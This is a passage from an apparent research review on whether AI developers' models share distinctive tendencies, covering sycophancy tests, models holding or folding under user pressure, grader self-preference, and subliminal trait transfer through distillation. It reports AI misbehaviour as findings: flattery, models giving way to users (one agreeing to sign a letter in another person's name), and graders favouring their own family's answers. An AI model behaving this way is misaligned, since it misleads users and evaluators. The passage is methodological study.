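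Capability can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored slightly better than Opus 4.6 on three of the four scales for which Bosnjakovic gives both results. A single factor would also put the developers in nearly the same order on every scale, but OpenAI came first on four scales and last on the one about treating people as instruments.

Researchers can remove the common factor and see what remains, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does for benchmark results. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half of the variance. The second separated out models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This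 component was only borderline significant, and it concerns skills rather than values. But the same approach would suit Bosnjakovic's data. If the developers kept their order after an adjustment for each model's capability, the case for house views would be much stronger.

### Shifts that developers share

Bosnjakovic also compared older and newer models from the same developer. Across four changes of major version, the newer model scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons:

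| Developer | Older and newer model | Newer model better |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The later model scored better in only 12 of 22 comparisons between smaller updates, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which is about what chance would produce. The improvement therefore seems to come with major retraining. Since it appears at several developers, it belongs mostly to the shared term $\gamma_g$. The statistical test treats the 30 comparisons as independent, but they come from four pairs of models, so the consistency across companies is more persuasive than the reported p-value of 0.00003.

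Newer models are not less sycophantic on every test. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave three generations of Gemini 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement, and scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.71, worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Bosnjakovic found the opposite for the same two models on all eight scales. Filling in a blank is a different task from replying to someone who demands praise, and training may improve one without improving the other. Keough's best third-generation model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model was also the main judge of the replies, but an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave lower sycophancy scores overall.

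*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports no trend towards more sycophancy across 102 models from 17 companies. It measured sycophancy by counting the points in a model's first reply that supported or opposed the user's initial leaning. The trend over time evidently depends on which form of sycophancy researchers measure.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, shows how much a single phrase can matter. The study uses 20 everyday choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. A model must answer yes or no, either to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") or to one with a tag that asks for confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The tag effect is the difference in how often the model agrees:

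$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right?}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{neutral})$$

Parikh asks about both options, so a model's preference for one of them cancels out. A positive effect means the model agrees more when the user seeks confirmation, and a negative effect means it agrees less.

In the first version, which covered 45 models, Parikh reported that the effect went from positive to negative within every developer's line. The October 2026 version covers 106 models, and the change appears in five of six lines. GPT models went from +4 percentage points (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to -28 (GPT-6.1 Sol), and Claude models from +7 (Claude 3 Haiku) to -39 (Claude Sonnet 5.5). DeepSeek's models were the exception, ranging from 0 to +21. This makes them the better candidate for a house view here, because the other developers' models all shifted in the same direction.

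The positive starting points are less certain than the negative end points. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the effect for one older Qwen model fell from +16 to 0, so part of the apparent agreement came from a tendency to answer "yes". Almost all the clearly negative effects remained.

The change of sign also depends on how the neutral question is worded. If the question names both options, the trend across releases is weaker and comes largely from GPT models and models that almost never say yes. If it asks "Should I go with Luna?", models from every generation tend to agree less after the tag, and release order no longer predicts the size of the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers show why the wording matters. When asked whether Luna is the better choice, it said yes to 24% of the neutral questions and 4% of the tagged ones. When the question named both options,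 it said yes to only 2% of the neutral questions, so the tag could hardly lower the rate. When asked whether to go with one option, it said yes to 59% without the tag and 8% with it. The models' ranking by tag effect was more stable than the sign of the effect. Tag effects under the original wording had a correlation of 0.79 with those under the wording that named both options, and 0.56 with those under "Should I go with Luna?".

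The newer models do not resist users' preferences in general. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly, by 24 points on average. OpenAI trained against sycophancy after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Parikh mentions this as a documented change in one developer's training but does not claim that it caused the trend.

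### Whether a model holds its position, and how

Parikh's other main study, *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), measures how models behave under sustained pressure. Parikh sent 60 models from 13 developers scripted conversations in which the user pushes for four turns. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, another wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and a third wants encouragement to quit a job and trade shares. For each conversation, Parikh decided in advance what position the model should keep. Six language models then read every transcript and recorded whether the model had kept that position or given it up. They also labelled the model's manner using 17 codes, such as naming the user's feelings or warning of consequences. A code counted if at least three of the six readers marked it.

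Whether a model holds its position depends mainly on its generation. In an earlier panel of 38 models, Parikh found that the oldest third gave up their position in 43% of conversations, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. In the panel of 60, newer models again gave way less often (a correlation of -0.67 with release date). More capable models also gave way less often, even among models from the same developer, so that pattern did not arise simply because some companies have newer line-ups. But capability and release date are so closely correlated that the study can't separate their effects.

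Manner depends more on the developer. Parikh measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between models that is explained by who made them. To see what chance would produce, he shuffled the developers' names among the models, a check missing from Bosnjakovic's analysis. With shuffled names, η² averaged about 0.16 and exceeded 0.28 less than one time in twenty. With the real names, it was between 0.43 and 0.59 for six of the 17 codes. For whether the model folded, it was 0.27, or 0.19 after adjusting for release date, and neither value was significant.

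Parikh then wrote six new scenes and stated in advance which patterns he expected. This is close to a real prediction test, although most of the models were the same as before. The table gives the share of conversations in which each developer's models showed a habit, with the average for all models in brackets.

| Developer | Habit | First three scenes | Six new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Holds and names the user's feelings | 77% (41%) | 78% (49%) |
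| Anthropic | Holds and warns of consequences | 63% (38%) | 80% (43%) |
| OpenAI | Holds and warns of consequences | 16% (38%) | 28% (43%) |
| Google | Holds and cites its own nature or rules | 37% (12%) | 16% (6%) |
| Meta | Folds and writes the requested document | 29% (5%) | 23% (11%) |

Four of the six codes again differed by developer: naming feelings, offering an alternative, warning while holding, and warning while folding. The other two, citing itself and writing the document, did not pass the test across all six scenes, partly because they occur mainly in the three scenes that call for a refusal.

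Some of these differences could still come from how often models hold, since a model that folds cannot warn while holding. When Parikh counted only conversations in which the model held, developers still differed in the new scenes in how often their models named feelings and warned, but not in how often they offered an alternative. Warning while holding is the clearest house habit of the six, because it is also almost unrelated to capability. Naming feelings is more common in newer models from every developer, so it depends on both the developer and when the model was released.

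The six readers that did the coding were language models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The differences remained when Parikh removed each company's readers in turn. Human readers agreed with one another less than the model readers did, and agreement between human and model readers was low on some codes until Parikh reviewed the disputed labels. The results of a simple search for empathetic phrases, which used no model as judge, correlated at 0.71 with the coded rate of naming feelings.

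The new scenes also complicate the division between whether and how. In them, folding did differ by developer: models folded in 7% of conversations for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI, 44% for Google and 58% for Meta. Much of the gap came from a scene in which a user wants to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and asks the model to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in this scene in both runs, and seven of them folded nowhere else. GPT-6 Sol, for example, warned the user twice, then congratulated them and apologised for focusing on the risks.

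Parikh's rules count such an apology as folding, because the model takes back its warning. In this scene, 87% of the folds were apologies of this kind that did not endorse the plan. One could just as reasonably call them a way of responding to someone who has already heard the warning. On that reading, OpenAI's high rate is evidence that its recent models share a habit, but poor evidence that they give in more readily in general. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards held in every conversation until Claude Opus 5.5, which folded in both runs of the nursing scene and agreed to sign a reference letter in a former manager's name.

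### Tendencies that reverse

A difference between developers can be large at any one time and still fail to last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics, ten of which test cooperation. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Yet OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions:

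| Developer | Models, oldest first | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

Among the oldest models in the table, OpenAI's were cooperative and Google's were uncooperative, but neither description held two generations later. This change appears in the grid as a large $\delta_{dg}$. Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a fall from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller type of model. The fall is still large among the Mini models alone.

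OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the low rates may be specific to OpenAI's small models. The opponents also differed, because the small models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the larger ones played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. The same problem affects the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models, which cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time.

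Affonso also compared the reasoning that models wrote while choosing a move. Anthropic's models used similar language across sizes and versions, and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models. Each OpenAI model resembled some other developer's models more than it resembled OpenAI's other models. With Anthropic's models excluded, the rest no longer clustered by developer. Some developers may therefore have a recognisable house style while others have none, and an average across developers would hide this difference.

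### A developer's account of a habit that persisted

Outside researchers can see that a habit recurs in successive releases, but they rarely learn how it got there. OpenAI described one way this can happen when it explained why its models mentioned goblins. The Nerdy reward made the word "goblin" more common in the answers a model produced during training, and reusing those answers for supervised fine-tuning could then make it even more common.

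GPT-5.5 is the most telling case of a habit continuing without the product feature that encouraged it. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but in ordinary use it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its fine-tuning data contained creature words, which is consistent with the habit being passed on through examples written by earlier models, though OpenAI does not report how many of the examples those models wrote.

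In OpenAI's usage figures, mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking also fell after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. They fell because users could no longer select the prompt that had produced so many of them, not because of training. A researcher who tracked only public conversations could have mistaken the drop for a change in the model. The habit also grew between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, within one major version, while Bosnjakovic's scales showed no consistent movement between such updates.

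## Errors that can look like a house view

Two developers' models can score differently on a test, even when it is repeated, for reasons other than the developers' choices. The difference may come from how the models use the answer scale, which model sizes the researcher happened to pick, the grader, or text that one developer took from another developer's model. Checks exist for all of these errors, though some checks require testing many more models.

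### Answering habits that pass for traits

When asked how far they agree with a list of statements, some respondents agree with almost anything. Psychologists call a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, whatever the statement, a response bias. They detect it by including statements with opposite meanings. For example, a nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Agreement with both is better evidence of response bias than of nervousness.

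Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models, 46 with downloadable weights and 10 proprietary. Each model answered a 300-item personality inventory, with every item in a new conversation. The researchers treat an answer as a combination of trait, bias and noise:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

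Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and -1 for a reverse item, where it indicates less. A trait moves a model's average answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, and a bias moves them in the same direction. The two averages therefore correlate negatively across many respondents if traits dominate, and positively if biases do.

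The correlations for the inventory's five traits ranged from -0.69 to -0.82 among 20,993 people who had taken it, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That share is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the range for models to about 78% to 87%.

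It doesn't follow that 81% to 90% of the differences in every questionnaire score are bias. Researchers normally flip the answers to reverse items before averaging. If a share $p$ of the items are reverse items, the expected score is then

$$\theta_i + (1 - 2p)\,b_i$$

A model's bias toward agreeing with statements cancels out if a questionnaire has equal numbers of forward and reverse items. In the neuroticism scale, 27 of the 60 items are reverse items, so a bias of one point per item moves the score by only 0.1. On a scale with no reverse items, the same bias moves the score by a full point. If one developer's models all tended to agree with statements, that developer would appear to have a house view on whatever such a scale measured.

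An unbalanced questionnaire can also look more reliable than a balanced one, because the same response habit affects every item. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers were less consistent the more evenly a test mixed forward and reverse items (a correlation of -0.95). Choice tasks had the same weakness as self-descriptions. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B appears to seek risk. Parikh's study of the word "right?" guarded against one form of this bias by asking about both options.

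Meyer and colleagues did not compare developers, and they consider ten proprietary models too few for statistical inference. Those ten showed about half as much bias as the open models (0.23 versus 0.48 on the paper's index, where the average person scores 0.09). A developer's models could share an answering habit because of how the company trains them, but it would be a mistake to call that habit anxiety or caution.

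Models still differ once the bias is gone. In *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each. The paper divides the variation in ratings into four parts: what all the models agreed on about a word, each model's general lean, each model's particular judgement of that word, and noise. The particular judgements made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual judgements on one scale were also easier to predict from its own judgements on the other scales than from other models' judgements. The ten include two models from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, so the data could show whether models from the same developer share such judgements, but the analysis treats each model separately.

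### Self-descriptions that shift or mislead

Even when the items are balanced, a model's answers can still change with the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used their PERSIST framework to give models personality questionnaires in 250 random question orders. They turned off random sampling, so only the order changed. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

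A researcher who uses one fixed order could therefore mistake an effect of the order for a difference between two companies. Averaging over a trait's items reduces this error. If nine items shifted independently, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.1, but one early question may well push several later answers in the same direction. Asking every question in a new conversation removes the effect of order but not of wording. For the four largest models in that comparison, rephrasing the questions caused more variation than reordering them. Letting models reason before answering also usually made their answers less consistent. The remedy is to use the same large set of orders and wordings for every model and to include the resulting spread in the uncertainty.

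Even a stable self-description can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic requests for advice. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The researchers told 25 models to recommend one course of action and compared the recommendations with the models' answers to questionnaire-style statements. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But in scenarios where people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

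Models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behaviour even when the questionnaire is designed for language models rather than humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. A comparison of developers based on self-descriptions could therefore get the direction of a difference wrong.

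The Google study also suggests that models from different families may differ less than one might expect, which would leave less for a house view to explain. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer per scenario from each of ten models from different families. Even where people split evenly between the two actions, an average of more than 83% of the models chose the same action. If each model had chosen at random, the average would have been about 62%. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) instead stressed that leading models lean in different directions on contested questions, and suggested that differences in training explain this. Both findings can hold, because models that agree on most scenarios can still differ in their average for a trait. But the post highlights only one model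 from each of five companies, which is too few to show a house view.

### Hundreds of answers from three models

Suppose a researcher puts 175 questions to each of three models from one developer. That yields 525 answers, but as Bosnjakovic warns, they are not independent evidence about the developer. If $n$ is the number of answers per model and $\rho$ is now the correlation between two answers from the same model, the variance of the developer's average grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

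$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 gives $1 + 174 \times 0.05 = 9.7$. Dividing 525 by 9.7 leaves an effective sample of about 54. The true standard error is then 3.1 times as large as one calculated without the correlation. A difference that appeared to be five standard errors is therefore only 1.6, which is not significant by the usual standard.

Asking each model more questions hardly increases the effective sample, which with $k$ models can never exceed $k/\rho$, or 60 in this example. Increasing the answers per model from 175 to 1,000 raises it only from 54 to 59, while increasing the number of models from three to six doubles it. The correlation can also be far higher than 0.05. At 0.9, roughly the level in Sakhawat and colleagues' repeated questionnaires, the 525 answers would be equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, barely more than the number of models.

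The design effect depends on a correlation that three models are too few to estimate well. A permutation test avoids this problem by reducing each model to a single average score. The researcher reassigns the developers' names to the models in every possible way and counts how often the difference between developers is at least as large as the real one. With two developers and three models each, there are 20 possible arrangements. Even if every model from one developer scores above every model from the other, swapping the two developers' names gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

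| Models per developer | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Four models per developer are enough for a single comparison, but studies usually make several. Comparing every pair among six developers takes 15 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. A difference between two developers could meet that threshold only if the study included at least six models from each.

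It is easier to show that developers differ at all. Eighteen models can be divided among six developers, three to each, in more than 137 billion ways, so an overall test can produce a very small p-value. Parikh ran a test of this kind by shuffling names among 60 models. Such a test can show that the developer matters for a habit without showing which two developers differ.

Each of the 25 models in Contreras's study answered every item 30 times. To keep these repeated answers from inflating the sample, he weighted them in the main statistical analysis so that each model counted once. He also repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, which is an easy way to find results that depend on a single company. Four of the five traits kept much the same structure throughout. The fifth, verbosity, changed markedly without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original structure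 fell to 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

### Differences that come with the developer's name

A permutation test assumes that developer names would be interchangeable if developers had no effect. That assumption fails if one company's models in the study are mostly small. For example, if small models score 2.0 on a sycophancy scale and large ones 1.2, whoever made them, a developer with two small models and one large one averages 1.73, while a developer with one small model and two large ones averages 1.47. The gap of 0.27 comes only from the choice of models.

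Model size matters for traits of this kind. Among the open models that Tosato and colleagues tested, larger ones scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on narcissism and psychopathy. In Google's advice scenarios, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance at matching a choice that eight in ten people had made. Meta's last place in Bosnjakovic's ranking depended heavily on one small model, so it may reflect that model's size rather than a house view.

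Most companies don't publish the size of their proprietary models, so researchers often have to use price tier as a substitute. A company's "mini" or "flash" model is a better match for another company's cheap model than for its flagship. Researchers also need to match release dates. If newer models from every developer change their answers less often under pressure, a study that includes one company's latest models and another's older ones will make the first company look firmer.

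Matching limits how small a p-value a few models can produce. Suppose a researcher pairs a small, a medium and a large model from one developer with similar models from another, and swaps the developers' names only within pairs. Three pairs allow only eight arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs. Statistical adjustment for size or date makes better use of few models, but only if the two developers' models overlap in size or date. If one developer contributes only large models and the other only small ones, the researcher has to extrapolate to models that aren't in the sample. Adjusting for capability can also hide part of the effect of a company's training, if that training makes its models both more capable and less sycophantic.

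Language is easier to control, because a researcher can ask every model the same questions in the same languages. Shao and colleagues did this in Chinese and English, and found it harder to recognise a model across languages than within one. They recommend treating language as an experimental condition and reporting the uncertainty for each language separately. A test in English alone can still be fair to all developers, but it only supports claims about how their models behave in English.

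The system prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model in a way that gave it a preference for wolves. The system prompt during training identified the model as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. With that same prompt, 97.9% of the model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% without a system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's standard prompt. This was a deliberately induced quirk in one small model, but it shows that a tendency can depend almost entirely on a sentence that the user never sees. Researchers should therefore test each model both with its usual system prompt and with a neutral prompt shared by all the models.

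### Graders and questions from one developer

Many studies use one language model to grade the answers of others. If graders give higher scores than deserved to models from their own developer, a study with a single grader will make that developer look better than it is. But a Qwen grader scoring Qwen's answers above other models' answers isn't enough to show favouritism, because Qwen's answers may be better.

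Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, solved this by keeping the answers the same and changing the grader. They used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had a grader from each family choose between answers to 194 prompts, for every pair of families and in both orders. No model graded its own answers. Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons that grader family $j$ awarded to answers from family $c$, with ties counting as half. The favouritism of family $f$ is then

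$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The quality of family $f$'s answers affects both terms equally and cancels.

| Family of the answers | Share won with own family's grader | Average share with the other graders | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi graders favoured their own families equally, but the misleading method, which compares how one grader treats different families, would have made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not biased at all. Familiarity may partly explain this preference. Graders found text from their own family more predictable, and the estimated effect fell by 61% after Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this. Answer order was also a problem, because swapping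 the two answers changed which one the grader preferred in 55.4% of cases.

Not every model family favours itself in every study. *Play Favorites (2025)* reports that Claude and GPT graders gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Precise grading criteria don't remove the bias. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models (2026)*, graders could be over 50% more likely to pass an answer that had failed an objective criterion if they had written it themselves. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, also a study of medical answers, graders favoured their own answers even when they couldn't see who had written them, and the bias was slightly smaller when they could.

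As a safeguard, researchers often keep graders from scoring their own developer's models. Contreras did this with Claude, GPT and Gemini graders, so only the GPT and Gemini graders scored Claude's answers, while all three scored Llama's. If the Claude grader is unusually strict, Llama will look worse for that reason alone, unless the researcher corrects for each grader's strictness. It is safer to have every grader score every answer, and then check whether the difference between developers remains when each company's grader is left out, as Parikh did.

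Graders from different companies can also share a bias, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it. In Contreras's study, model graders' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. Model graders would therefore rate a developer whose models write long answers as more verbose than people would. People seem to care more about what the extra words are for. A sample of human ratings is the best way to detect this kind of shared bias.

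The questions may also favour one developer. Tosato and colleagues used a Qwen model to rephrase their questionnaires, and Qwen models were among those they tested. Two of the researchers checked the rephrasings, which guards against changes in meaning but doesn't remove Qwen's style. Since graders respond to familiar text, models might also answer differently when a model from their own family wrote the question, though Awuni and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could test it by having models from several developers write equivalent questions and checking whether the ranking of developers depends on which model wrote them.

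### Habits borrowed from another developer

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. If a company distills a competitor's model, its own model may pick up habits that then look like the company's house view. Those habits also look less distinctive of the competitor, because both companies' models now share them.

If the borrowed text openly displays the habit, the new model can learn it by imitation. In a controlled test, opinions passed from one model to another through distillation. Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that removing the visible examples is not always enough to prevent this. As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a system prompt to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and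 fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the system prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and explained it by their shared starting weights. When two networks start with the same weights, training one to reproduce the other's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait. Different base models don't share starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

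A shared base now looks helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students under different settings. For comparison, they also trained control students on numbers from teachers with no preference. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much such students exceeded their matched controls:

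| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row showed more transfer than chance would produce, but the effect was usually small when the models did not share a starting point. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, a side effect that a company would try to avoid.

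The result changes if the student has access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In that setup, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. A company can get these probabilities from its own models or from a competitor's downloadable ones. If it has only text from a competitor's paid service, it normally lacks them, so the experiments with numbers are the closer comparison.

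Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar gap with 25,800 number sequences. The student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest addition and 3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with it. Since developers train on very large datasets, the lack of transfer from full fine-tuning in small experiments is weak evidence that their models are unaffected.

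For house views, this hidden route matters most within one company. If a developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs and both share a base, the new model could inherit a tendency that nobody can find by reading the training data. Between companies, preferences are more likely to spread through ordinary text. In a variant of the experiment, the teacher answers everyday instructions instead of continuing numbers, and preferences pass between different base models. Feng and colleagues note that these answers keep subtle traces of the preference even after filtering, which human readers and model graders can often spot.

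Outsiders rarely know whose text a company trained on, so they have to rely on indirect signs. If a company's models borrowed a habit from a competitor's, they should resemble that competitor's models more than the field in general. The habit should also appear in the competitor's models first and be missing from the company's models that predate the borrowing. But two companies that bought similar training data could produce the same pattern. Only a controlled experiment by someone with access to the training data can show whether the habit was borrowed.

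## Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions

When two companies' released models differ, the difference may already have existed in their base models. If both bases are public, researchers can find out by giving the same test to each base and to the model made from it. The change from one to the other shows what post-training did to the trait. To compare two developers, researchers subtract one developer's change from the other's, a calculation known as a difference in differences:

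$$(\text{post}_A - \text{base}_A) - (\text{post}_B - \text{base}_B)$$

Suppose that developer A's base model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time and its released model 70%. For developer B, the figures are 55% and 60%. Post-training added 30 points for A and 5 for B, so the difference in differences is 25 points. Comparing only the released models would show a gap of just 10 points, because A's base model started 15 points below B's. The gap between released models always equals the gap between base models plus the difference in differences, here -15 + 25 = 10.

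The calculation shows when a difference arose, but not necessarily whose choices produced it. Developers also choose their pretraining data, so A's low starting point could be part of a house view.

Percentage points can also mislead when the base models start at very different rates. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the odds more than triple in the first case and grow by half in the second. It helps to check that a difference between developers holds in both percentage points and odds.

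### Early comparisons of political opinions

Some of the first comparisons of this kind concerned political opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew Research survey questions and compared models' answers with those of different groups of people. Models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models did.

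In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and five base models. Most tests placed most of the conversational models left of centre, but not the base models. Rozado called the base results inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions coherently, so the comparison does not establish that post-training created the lean.

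Incoherent answers pull a score towards the centre. Suppose a base model would score 4 points left of centre if it answered every question coherently. If half its answers are random, and random answers average out at the centre, it will score about 2 points left of centre. Post-training that only taught it to answer coherently would double its measured lean without changing its opinions.

Rozado's follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again found that base models scored near the centre on three orientation tests, but three other methods found a very mild left lean in them. Part of the apparent shift after post-training may therefore have come from the tests.

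### Giving both models a fair test

Post-trained models are designed for input formatted as a conversation, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and base models are not. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show how much this difference matters in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the hint but chooses the hinted wrong option with it. The table shows how often models caved, counting only questions that both the base and the post-trained model answered correctly without the hint.

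| Model | Plain text: base, post-trained | Chat format: base, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9%, 62.4% | 0.0%, 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5%, 25.1% | 2.0%, 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1%, 58.4% | 0.0%, 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8%, 19.3% | 45.9%, 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8%, 7.8% | 20.5%, 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1%, 43.0% | 19.4%, 77.4% |

Post-training seems to have made Llama much more likely to abandon a correct answer after a hint in chat format, but less likely to in plain text. The chat result is misleading because four of the six base models, including Llama's, answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in that format even without a hint. This behavior can be measured only on questions that a model first answered correctly, which left 40 questions for the Llama comparison.

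Comparisons between developers have the same problem. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in the table, the difference in differences is about 15 points in plain text and 79 in chat format. The table also shows why one pair of models per developer isn't enough. In plain text, post-training lowered caving by 45 points in Google's larger Gemma model but by only 7 or 8 points in the smaller one, and the smaller model's drop was not statistically significant.

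Testing both models in plain text is fairer, though it tests the released model in a format its users rarely see. Another option is to put sample conversations in the base model's prompt, but these can change the trait being measured. When Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary exchanges, written as chat turns, before each question, the Llama base model caved on 46% of the questions in a matched comparison. It never caved when the same exchanges were written as plain questions and answers.

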